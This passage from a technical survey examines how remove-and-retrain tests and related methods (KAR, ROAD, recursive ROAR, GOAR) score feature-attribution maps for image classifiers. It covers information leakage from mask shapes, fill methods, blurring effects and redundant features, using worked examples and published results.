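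A defender of ROAR can fairly reply that a neural network would not ignore an exact copy. If a linear model starts with weights near zero and learns by gradient descent, it gives two identical features nearly equal weights. Hooker and colleagues exclude models that explicitly select features, and advise testers, before retraining, to blank out any inputs that such a model is known to ignore. In the example, testers would blank $x_2$ everywhere. Removing $x_1$ would then leave nothing to learn from, and the correct map would get the best score.

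But copies in real data are seldom exact. Suppose $x_1$ is ten times as large, so it is 10 or −10 while $x_2$ is still 1 or −1. Gradient descent from zero now gives $x_1$ ten times the weight of $x_2$. Because its value is also ten times as large, $x_1$ contributes 100 times as much to the output. Removing $x_1$ cuts the frozen model's output by 99%, but a new model trained on $x_2$ alone is still always right. The frozen model barely uses $x_2$ because $x_1$ was easier to learn from, not because anyone selected a feature. In a deep network, testers cannot blank out such little-used features in advance, because the map's purpose is to identify them.

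The frozen-model test succeeds in this example because the model is so simple that setting a feature to 0 does no harm. Removing pixels from a photograph would still cause distribution shift. The example therefore proves that retraining can hide the difference between a right map and a wrong one, but not that a frozen-model test would find that difference in a real network.

### When a less faithful map scores better

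Another reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised a possibility worse than a tie. In one version of the MNIST digits, a patch in the corner of each image gives away the answer. The reviewer asked whether, for a network that reads only the patch, ROAR would score a map that highlights only the patch below one that also highlights the digit.

A network that classifies digits by a patch in the image stays accurate as long as the patch remains a reliable clue in the test images. If the patch is removed, a new network learns to read the digit, and accuracy stays high. If the digit is removed too, accuracy falls to the level of guessing. ROAR therefore favours the map that credits the digit, although the original network never used it. This failure matters because engineers who use attribution maps for debugging want to find this kind of shortcut.

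*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* proves a more extreme version, in which the better-scoring map contains no information about the model. In its example, two features are independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. A third coin flip, $Z$, stands for everything that depends on the network and the attribution method, and it determines which feature the map ranks first. The tester removes the top-ranked feature by setting it to 0.

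Half the time this removes the first feature, and half the time it removes the second, which is irrelevant to the label. The best possible new model is then right 75% of the time. Now suppose someone adds together the two scores in each map, then gives the total to the first feature and slightly less to the second. All the maps become identical, so they no longer contain any information about $Z$. The test now always removes the first feature, so the new model can only guess. Accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as a better score.

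The processing step happens to favour the feature that determines the label. If it had favoured the other one, accuracy would have risen to 100%. So the proof shows that a map's score can improve while the map loses all information about the model, but not how often this happens.

### What a fall in accuracy establishes

The reviewer who described the shortcut told Hooker and colleagues that ROAR trains many new models and so does not test faithfulness to the original one, and asked them to state more clearly what it measures. A third reviewer raised the paper's rating after reading their response but still had this concern. In its summary of the reviews, the conference asked for significant changes to the exposition.

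In the published paper, Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR by going through the possible results.

If accuracy falls, they consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. There is a good argument for this. If the original network had ignored all the removed pixels, it would give the same answers on the altered images as on the clean ones and still be right 76.68% of the time. A new network of the same design could learn the same function and do equally well. But when the top 90% of pixels chosen by VarGrad were removed, new networks reached only 10.41%. Unless training went badly wrong, the original network must have used some of those pixels. Unfamiliarity with the holes doesn't explain the drop well, because the new networks had trained on images with holes.

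This conclusion applies to the removed pixels as a group. It does not show that the original network used all of them, or that the map ranked them well relative to one another. In the shortcut example, the map that highlights both the patch and the digit produces a large fall even though half of what it highlights is wrong.

Accuracy may also stay high because the removed inputs were useless to the model. Hooker and colleagues include inputs that are informative but that the model can't use. For instance, a linear model can't separate small values from large ones if the label depends only on the distance from zero. A new linear model can't either, so the input rightly counts as unimportant. This is a good reason to retrain a network of the same design, since a more capable one might use evidence that the original couldn't.

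Finally, accuracy may stay high because other features carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues argue that testers can detect this redundancy by removing different shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy is removed. With the two identical features, accuracy does stay at 100% when the first is removed and fall to 50% when the second is removed. But this happens with both the correct map and the reversed map, so testers can infer from the fall that there were copies, but not which one the model used.

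High accuracy after removal is thus much harder to interpret than low accuracy, and ROAR's most quoted finding involves high accuracy. On Birdsnap, for example, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered accuracy far less than random removal did. The remaining pixels still held plenty of information about the birds, but the original network may have relied on the removed pixels if their neighbours could replace them. Comparing the result with random removal controls for the number of pixels removed but not for how replaceable they are. Removing VarGrad's highest-scored pixels left accuracy low, so ROAR gives stronger evidence that VarGrad's maps contain something the network uses than that Integrated Gradients' maps do not, though this comparison doesn't account for the shape of the removed area.

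Sarpong and Commey call ROAR and KAR defensible because both tests explicitly control for distribution shift. This is a good answer to the complaint about frozen-model tests, but it does not address the complaint about retraining. They also write that removing features according to a faithful map should lower accuracy substantially more than random removal does. In the example with two identical features, the correct map fails this requirement because accuracy stays at 100% whichever feature the tester removes.

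### Recomputing the map after each removal

A partial remedy for redundancy is to recompute the maps from the retrained model after each round and use them to choose the next features to remove. Madsen and colleagues (2021) turned this into recursive ROAR, a test for text models.

The example with two identical features can be extended with a third, $x_3$, which is pure noise. The model still uses only $x_1$, so a perfect attribution method gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ the same score of zero. In ordinary ROAR, the tester may remove $x_1$ and then $x_3$. Accuracy then stays at 100%, and the perfect method appears to have failed. In recursive ROAR, once $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model has to use $x_2$, so the recomputed map ranks $x_2$ first. After two removals only noise remains, and accuracy is 50%. If a method always ranked the features backwards, the tester would remove an unused feature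 each time, and accuracy would still be 100% after two removals.

Recursive ROAR can therefore distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones when features have copies. It does so by moving even further from the original model, since only the first round of maps explains that model and each later round explains a replacement. A method could rank the original network's features badly and still do well on the replacements. This is acceptable for someone choosing a method to use on many models, but less so for someone checking the maps of one particular network. Madsen and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the model and the task, so a good result for one series of models may not hold for another.

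Recursive ROAR is also slow, because each network can start training only after the previous one finishes, whereas in ordinary ROAR the networks for different shares of removed pixels can train at the same time.

### True to the model or true to the data

A dispute about Shapley values has the same structure. To compute them, one has to say what a model would predict if it had only some of the features. Sarpong and Commey describe two main answers. In the interventional version, the absent features take values from a reference distribution, regardless of what the present features are. In the conditional version, one averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the present features:

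$$v^{\mathrm{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that are present. The two versions agree in general only if the features are independent of one another. The pair of identical features is as far from independent as possible. For the model $f(x) = x_1$ and an input where both features are 1, with an average of 0 over the data, the values are:

| Features present | None | $x_1$ only | $x_2$ only | Both |
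|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley rule averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The interventional version gives $x_1$ all the credit. The conditional version gives each feature half, even though the model never uses $x_2$, because the value of $x_2$ determines the value of $x_1$.

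In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that neither version is correct for every purpose. They used credit risk as an example where the explanation should be true to the model. A rejected applicant wants to know which inputs the lender's model responded to, and a feature that merely resembles one of them is no help. Their other example was biological discovery, where researchers use the model to learn about the data. If two genes carry the same signal, a researcher probably wants to know about both.

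A frozen-model test belongs with the interventional version, since it overwrites the absent features without regard to the present ones. Retraining is closer to the conditional version, but it goes a step further. A new network that learns to predict the label $Y$ from the remaining features approximates

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

and the original model $f$ does not appear in this expression. A tester could bring it back by training the new network to predict the original network's outputs instead of the labels. This would help when the original makes systematic mistakes, since the new network would then have to reproduce them. It would not separate the two identical features, because either one predicts $f(x)$ perfectly.

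ROAR therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which regions of a scan contain information about a disease that the rest of the scan lacks. It is much less useful to an auditor. If a lender's model uses a forbidden column and another column contains almost the same information, removing the forbidden column and retraining will barely change the accuracy, even though the original model depended on that column.

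For images, even the expression above is too simple. A map removes different pixels from each picture, so the new network can use both the remaining colours and the positions of the blanks. It learns something closer to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S, S]$, and the positions in $S$ can themselves reveal the label.

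## How the shape of the removed area affects the score

A network trained on altered images can learn from the shape of the holes as well as from the remaining pixels. Attribution maps tend to give high scores to pixels on and around the object, so removing the top pixels often leaves a hole shaped like the object, and the network may be able to recognise a horse from its outline alone. Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and named it class information leakage.

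### Separating the pixels from their positions

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to describe what a network can learn. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. When two classes are equally common, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. A network can only guess if the input holds no information about the label, and it can classify perfectly if the input holds the full bit. An amount in between only narrows the best possible accuracy to a range, which for half a bit is 75% to 89%.

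Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together hold about the class is the same whichever of them one counts first:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x')$$

Rearranging this gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

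The outcome determines how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature information, which the tester wants to measure, is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the positions of the removed pixels reveal by themselves. The mitigator is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the outcome includes all the mask information.

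In their example, a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A sensible map gives the object the highest scores. Suppose the background is the same in both classes and the tester removes the whole object.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible holes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
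| Holes impossible to detect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

When the holes are visible, a new network can classify the images using only which side the hole is on. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so remove and retrain (ROAR) gives a perfect map the worst possible result.

In lowest-first removal, the same leak improves the score, because a map now scores better when accuracy is high. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that leads the tester to remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map contains no information about which pixels matter, but a new network can identify the class from the position of the blank area, so keep and retrain (KAR) gives the map the best possible score.

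Leakage should therefore raise accuracy in both tests, compared with random holes unrelated to the picture. The ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues fit this pattern. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and even the edge detector gave higher accuracy than random order in both ROAR and KAR. These results do not prove leakage, because informative pixels at both ends of the ranking would have the same effect.

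### A classifier that sees only the mask

Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which show the pixels a map selected but not their colours. They tried eight kinds of map: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

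They also checked whether a network could recover the mask from an altered image. When the fill was the mean colour, a small network with three convolutional layers identified the replaced pixels with almost no errors. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero for this fill, which Hooker and colleagues used.

A mask may reveal more than an outline, because the tester computes each map for a particular class, and the selection of pixels can also encode the original network's answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if the map explains the *true* label, the top-scored features can predict that label better than the whole input does. On average this cannot happen if the map explains the class that the model predicts, as in ROAR, because such a map depends only on the input and the model. But the selected features can still make the predicted class look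 more likely than it is.

Jethani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital note that contains the words "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" it might appear to imply 80%. This leak comes from hiding contrary evidence, so disguising the gap would not stop it. It matters most for lowest-first removal, where the tester shows the model only what the map ranks highest.

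### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues looked for a fill that makes the mask hard to detect. Ideally, the altered image and the mask would share no information, but this is impossible when both depend on the class. They therefore aim to minimize the shared information. When it is minimal, the mitigator roughly cancels the mask information.

Their method, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89, and between diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1:

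$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x_n + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x_n$$

Here $x$ is the missing pixel and each $x_n$ is one of its neighbours. If some of the neighbours are missing too, their equations have to be solved together. Suppose a vertical edge separates black pixels, with value 0, from white ones, with value 1, and the tester removes two adjacent pixels, $p$ on the black side and $q$ on the white side. The equations are $p = \tfrac{1}{6}q + \tfrac{1}{6}$ and $q = \tfrac{1}{6}p + \tfrac{2}{3}$, which give $p \approx 0.29$ and $q \approx 0.71$, so the edge is softer but still there. Finally, the tester adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect filled pixels by the fact that they are exact averages.

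The detection network made far more errors with this fill than with the mean colour. The table shows classification accuracy, in percent, after Rong and colleagues removed the pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients scored highest. The original network's accuracy on clean images was 84.5%.

| Share removed | Mean colour, new network | Mean colour, original network | Linear fill, new network | Linear fill, original network |
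|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 44.06 | 69.72 | 67.66 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 14.67 | 67.52 | 45.63 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 10.90 | 60.37 | 24.55 |

New networks were 5 to 7 points less accurate with the linear fill, even though it left the same original pixels in place. This difference is a better guide to the effect of leakage than the 80% accuracy on masks alone. The mask-only experiment shows that the positions of the removed pixels are enough for high accuracy, but the surviving pixels evidently contained most of the same information. Rong and colleagues go too far when they conclude that pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation".

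The original network did much better with the linear fill. With 10% of the pixels removed, the gap between it and a new network shrank from 31 points to 2. But the gap was still 22 points with half removed, so the linear fill reduces distribution shift without eliminating it.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids artificial fills by using networks with a backdoor, a planted weakness that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. The tester takes an image with the trigger and replaces the highest-scored pixels with those of the clean original. A good map should score the trigger's pixels highest, and replacing pixels elsewhere leaves the image unchanged, so the mask reveals very little. The method requires a clean copy of each image, which in practice limits it to networks with planted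 backdoors.

### Agreement between the removal orders

Rong and colleagues then asked whether the linear fill makes different tests agree. They ranked the eight attribution methods at each share of removed pixels and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated this on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs, and trained more than a thousand networks for it.

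| Tests compared | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, constant fill | Food-101, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, both frozen | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and frozen, highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and frozen, lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

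On CIFAR-10, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the best of its family in retrained lowest-first removal with both the mean-colour fill and the linear fill. In retrained highest-first removal, it went from worst with the mean-colour fill to best with the linear fill.

Because the retrained and frozen tests now ranked the methods similarly, Rong and colleagues argued that retraining was no longer worthwhile. They named their test, which uses a frozen model and the linear fill, Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the network that the map explains, so it avoids the general objection to retraining.

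The correlations between retrained and frozen tests were also high on Food-101, so this argument for ROAD is fairly solid for rankings. However, the agreement between removal orders did not recur on this dataset. In the frozen-model test, which ROAD uses, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03 when the linear fill replaced the constant one. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 were often so close that small differences changed the ranking.

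They suggest that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two orders, but two of their results count against this. On CIFAR-10, agreement improved almost as much for the frozen network, which never trains on altered images and so cannot learn what the holes mean. For that network, the reduction in distribution shift is a more likely cause. They also tried filling the holes with realistic patches from a generative adversarial network. This fill hid the mask best of all, but the two orders agreed only weakly with retraining (0.32) and not at all without it (−0.07). The fill also added new patterns to a dog's coat and left visible artifacts when most of the image was missing, which may have affected the agreement. Still, hiding the mask is evidently not enough to make the orders agree.

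It is also unclear how closely the two orders should agree. Rong and colleagues note that they may measure different qualities, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. They conclude that perfect agreement might not be desirable. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that disagreement is inherent because the removed and remaining features share information. If a map's high scores are scattered over a picture of a ship, both the top pixels and the rest still show the ship. Accuracy stays high in either order, which is good for the map's lowest-first score but bad for its highest-first score. A map with its high scores concentrated in one region can miss part of the ship's outline, but it does better highest-first because removing that whole region lowers accuracy.

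This second view fits the earlier example of a model with two redundant features, where each order favoured a different ranking although nothing was wrong with the fill. Whether the two orders agree therefore does not show whether a test is sound. A fill that looks natural is not necessarily neutral either. Picard and colleagues show that, even for a linear model, filling in removed pixels from their surroundings (inpainting) favours a different set of attribution methods than setting those pixels to zero.

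### Losing information and scoring better

The linear fill changes the values in the removed area but not its shape. Song, Cha and Seo argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) that the shape itself distorts the scores of both ROAR and ROAD.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $A$ be a map of the image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method that produced it. Let $\tilde{A}$ be the same map after a step such as blurring, which uses only the map and perhaps some independent random numbers. Then

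$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The condition on $X$ is necessary because the map depends on the picture as well as the network. The theorem does not rule out a better score for the processed map, so a better score alone does not show that a map contains more information about the network.

The two-coin-flip example from the previous section proves that this can happen. The label is the first of two independent features. $Z$ determines which feature the map ranks first, and the tester sets that feature to 0. The 75% accuracy follows from the inputs a new network receives.

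| Altered input | How often | Label | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | Always 1 | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 25% | 0 or 1 equally often | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 0 in three cases out of four | 75% |

These inputs hold 0.34 bits of information about the label. After the processing step, the tester always removes the first feature, so the altered input holds 0 bits about the label and the ROAR score improves. But the map's information about $Z$ falls from one bit to zero.

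The theorem concerns the total information in a map, but a removal test uses only the map's ranking of features. Blurring a noisy map adds no information, yet it might make the ranking more accurate. Similarly, the average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it estimates the temperature better than any one of them. A score may therefore improve after blurring because the test favours smooth maps or because the map has become better.

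### One block or scattered pixels

Song and colleagues tested the effect of shape with masks that contain no information about either the network or the picture. They used CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In one condition they removed random pixels, and in the other a single rectangle in a random position. They then retrained the network, with these accuracies in percent:

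| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

A network can largely compensate for scattered gaps by using the neighbouring pixels, but the inside of a large block has no intact pixels nearby. When half the image is missing, the shape of the removed area alone changes the score by 43 points.

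This is the clearest evidence in the paper, and it weakens the usual comparison with random order. A map whose high-scoring pixels form a compact area can beat randomly scattered pixels in ROAR even if it reflects nothing about the network. Hooker and colleagues made this comparison, so a random block would be a stricter control for the methods that did well. On their bird photographs, removing the 90% of pixels that VarGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy to 9.23%. The random block lowered it to 5.33% on CUB-200, but the datasets and training differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

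Song and colleagues next applied two filters to real maps. The Gaussian filter averages each score with those nearby, and the maximum filter replaces each score with the highest in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200), nine kinds of map (including simple baselines) and three shares of removed pixels, giving 81 comparisons per filter. They averaged each accuracy over five runs.

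| Test | Gaussian filter improved the score | Maximum filter improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The counts show the direction of the change but not its size, and some differences were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM alone showed no clear gain on any dataset, presumably because its maps are already so coarse that a little more blurring hardly changes them.

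The improvement in ROAD is expected from how the linear fill works. The fill can restore a single missing pixel quite well from its neighbours, as in the example with the black and white edge, but it can fill a large hole only with a smooth colour gradient. A fill that hides the mask may therefore do little to reduce the advantage of compact holes.

Song and colleagues measured how patchy a mask is by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions. Blurry masks have a low total variation. Across the unprocessed attribution methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. That is strikingly high for a quantity that can be calculated without the network. But it is only a correlation among a handful of methods, and the methods with smoother maps could also be the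 more faithful ones. Song and colleagues recommend publishing the total variation alongside any ROAR score.

The earlier paper *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced InputIBA, which adds noise to the input and looks for the pixels that must remain clean for the network to keep its prediction. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth region that can sustain the prediction by itself. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the other two did better because their maps were smooth. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the difference disappeared.

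Smoothness does not fully explain the results of that experiment. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. InputIBA did well even before smoothing, despite the fine detail in its maps.

### Blurring as a repair

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found the same effect of blurring but drew the opposite conclusion. They regard the fine grain in gradient maps as noise and think filtering it out corrects the maps.

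Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine grain in the gradient to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small group. The gradient then passes back through only one position in each group, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the grain. An untrained network had the same increase in fine grain, so this pattern cannot reflect what the network has learned. The researchers also found that a filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as the full one.

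They scored maps by the insertion score minus the deletion score, which combines the two removal orders on a frozen network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, filtering the gradient had these effects:

| Method | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

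The score does not independently test the repair, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter strength for each method and network to maximise it. They measured the gain on new images, so it is more than overfitting to particular pictures, but a bias towards smooth maps would carry over too. A different measure, which correlates attribution values with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, barely changed. They discount it because random maps with more fine detail score higher on it. The same test with random maps would be useful for the score that improved.

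Filtering the finished map also helped, but less than filtering the gradient before computing the map. The difference suggests that some of the improvement comes from actually reducing noise, since filtering the gradient acts closer to the noise's source. The checkerboard is good evidence of noise and the random blocks are good evidence of bias, so both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

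### Which shapes help in lowest-first removal

Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its highest-first score in ROAR and ROAD. They removed at most half of the pixels when they compared blurred with original maps, and they did not test lowest-first removal. There are reasons to expect blurring to have the opposite effect on the lowest-first score when the network is retrained.

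The results for random pixels and blocks suggest that a retrained network gets more information from scattered pixels, which sample the whole picture, than from a compact patch, which shows only one part of it. Scattered selections should therefore score better in KAR, where high accuracy is good. The ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues are consistent with this, since VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared were the best methods in ROAR and among the worst in KAR. When the network is frozen and the removed pixels are filled with a constant, scattered holes instead cause extra damage, as Grabska-Barwińska showed with maps from other images.

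| Test | Shape with the advantage |
|---|---|
| Frozen network, constant fill, highest-first | Scattered |
| Frozen network, constant fill, lowest-first | Compact |
| Retrained network, highest-first | Compact |
| Retrained network, lowest-first | Scattered, though nobody has tested this directly |

The linear fill probably has much the same effect as retraining here, because it also compensates for scattered gaps. If so, lowest-first removal in ROAD would also favour scattered maps.

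DiffROAR subtracts the accuracy on the bottom pixels from the accuracy on the top pixels, which may cancel some of these effects. Leakage tends to raise both accuracies, and compact masks tend to lower both. But the two accuracies may not change by the same amount, because the top pixels may form a compact patch while the rest surround it.

With a frozen network, smoother maps also do well on scores that combine lowest-first and highest-first removal. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used the symmetric relevance gain (the area between the two removal curves). They compared more than 300 ways of building maps by covering parts of an image, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

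Each method divided the image into about 49 segments and scored each one. Pihlgren and Främling then either gave every pixel the score of its segment or blended the scores across segment borders. Blending raised the average gain for every combination of segments and scoring formula, for example from 15.9% to 17.6% for RISE on a square grid. Segments that followed the contours of the image also helped. The scoring formula, which papers usually present as the main contribution, generally mattered less.

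Blending could also have raised the gain by breaking ties, even if smooth maps have no general advantage. Without blending, all the pixels in a segment have the same score, so the test removed them in an arbitrary order. Blending orders them sensibly, from the centre of the segment outwards.

### Subtracting the map instead of removing pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) proposed avoiding masks altogether. They treat an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and an attribution map as an arrow in that space. Removing a pixel moves the image along one axis to the fill value, regardless of the arrow's direction.

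They describe two faults that follow from this. First, the result depends on the choice of axes. If the difference between two classes is spread over many pixels, the tester must remove them all, but if the tester rotates the axes so that one points along the difference, a single removal is enough. Second, ROAR can miss differences among the relevant features. Suppose two examples differ by 1 in one feature, by 2 in another and by almost nothing in a third. One map gives the features scores of 1, 2 and 0, and another gives 2, 1 and 0. A new network can separate the examples until both useful features are gone, so accuracy falls after two removals with either map.

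GOAR works as follows.

1. Compute the map $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Subtract it, so that the image becomes $x - v$, with the size of $v$ setting the strength of the change.
3. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to bring the result back towards realistic images.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and count the examples that it has misclassified at any strength so far.

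The cumulative count is necessary because a large enough subtraction can push an example past the point where the classes overlap, and a network can then tell the classes apart again.

The diffusion model serves the same purpose as a fill that hides the mask. When Park and colleagues left it out, every attribution method did worse than a random arrow, and the new networks' gradient maps showed grid-like patterns. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the subtracted maps. Leakage can therefore occur whenever an alteration depends on the map and leaves a visible trace, even without a hole.

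To test GOAR against a known answer, Park and colleagues generated examples with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the correct arrow with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave worse scores to noisier arrows, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result for all of them. But every feature in this dataset is equally informative, so no ranking is better than any other, and a test of rankings should give the same result for every arrow. The experiment shows that GOAR measures an arrow's direction rather than how well it ranks the features.

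They also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares maps with the features an interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, is known to use. On its two real datasets and one synthetic one, they correlated the benchmark's six measures of agreement with the fall in performance measured with each test. All 18 correlations were positive for GOAR, most of them above 0.8, and all 18 were negative for ROAR, between −0.37 and −0.92.

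A consistently negative correlation suggests that ROAR was measuring something else, not just that it was unreliable. If the answer key consists of a logistic regression's weights, the gradient gives exactly the right map. But Picard and colleagues showed that, for linear models without retraining, setting features to zero favours methods that multiply the weight by the feature's value. GOAR may have the opposite bias. In its tests on real images and tables, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best, whereas in ROAR all the methods did worse than random order on the images.

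Running the diffusion model on all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on top of the retraining, and the model may fail to remove smooth, large-scale traces of a map. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the goal is to rank them rather than find a direction. GOAR subtracts high and low scores together, so it has no removal order and no lowest-first version.

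## Negative scores and the case for keeping the top features

Whereas GOAR and the linear fill change how the tester alters an image, Cai and colleagues change which features the tester removes. In a paper published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, they argue that remove and retrain (ROAR) underrates methods such as Integrated Gradients because it leaves features with large negative scores in the image, where a new network can learn from them. They recommend keeping the highest-scored features instead. This amounts to a defence of keep and retrain (KAR), which Hooker and colleagues had tried and set aside.

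### Why negative scores cause trouble

Features with strongly negative scores can be evidence for a different class. They rank last, so removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves them in place.

Cai and colleagues describe these features as secondary evidence. Take a class $y$, another class $y^*$, and two separate sets of features, $S_1$ and $S_2$. With $I$ for mutual information, $S_1$ is primary and $S_2$ secondary evidence for $y$ if

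$$I(S_1;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$$

Secondary evidence therefore says something about $y$, but less than the primary evidence does, and it says more about $y^*$.

Suppose a set of animal photographs has ten equally common classes, including tigers and zebras. Stripes are visible in every zebra picture, in half of the tiger pictures and in no others. Stripes may then get a positive score in explanations of "zebra" and a negative one in explanations of "tiger". Removing the highest-scoring features first erases the stripes from the zebras but leaves them on the tigers, so any altered picture that still shows stripes is of a tiger.

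### The theorem in numbers

The main theorem of the paper says that highest-first removal raises the information that secondary evidence carries about $y$. With 10,000 pictures, the example looks like this:

| | Tigers | Zebras | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Stripes visible before removal | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stripes visible after removal | 500 | 0 | 0 |

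Before anyone looks at a picture, the uncertainty about whether it shows a tiger is 0.469 bits. Stripes are visible in 15% of the original pictures, and a third of those show tigers, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. In the 85% without stripes, 0.323 bits remain. After removal, 5% of the pictures have stripes and all of them show tigers, while the other 95% leave 0.297 bits. The information that stripes give about "tiger or not" is therefore

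$$\text{before: } 0.469 - (0.15 \times 0.918 + 0.85 \times 0.323) \approx 0.06$$

$$\text{after: } 0.469 - (0.05 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 0.297) \approx 0.19$$

So the information about tigers triples. But a classifier has to choose among ten classes, and overall the removal loses more information than it adds. The information about "zebra or not" falls from 0.33 bits to 0.01, and that about the full ten-way label falls from 0.51 to 0.19. Someone who could see only whether a picture had stripes would name the right animal 20% of the time before removal and 15% afterwards, compared with 10% by guessing.

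The theorem thus shows only that removing the highest-ranked features first leaves behind information that the tester would have destroyed by erasing the stripes from both animals. It doesn't show that retrained networks will do better than they should after losing good evidence. Only experiments can show how much of ROAR's odd results this leftover information explains.

### What the proof assumes

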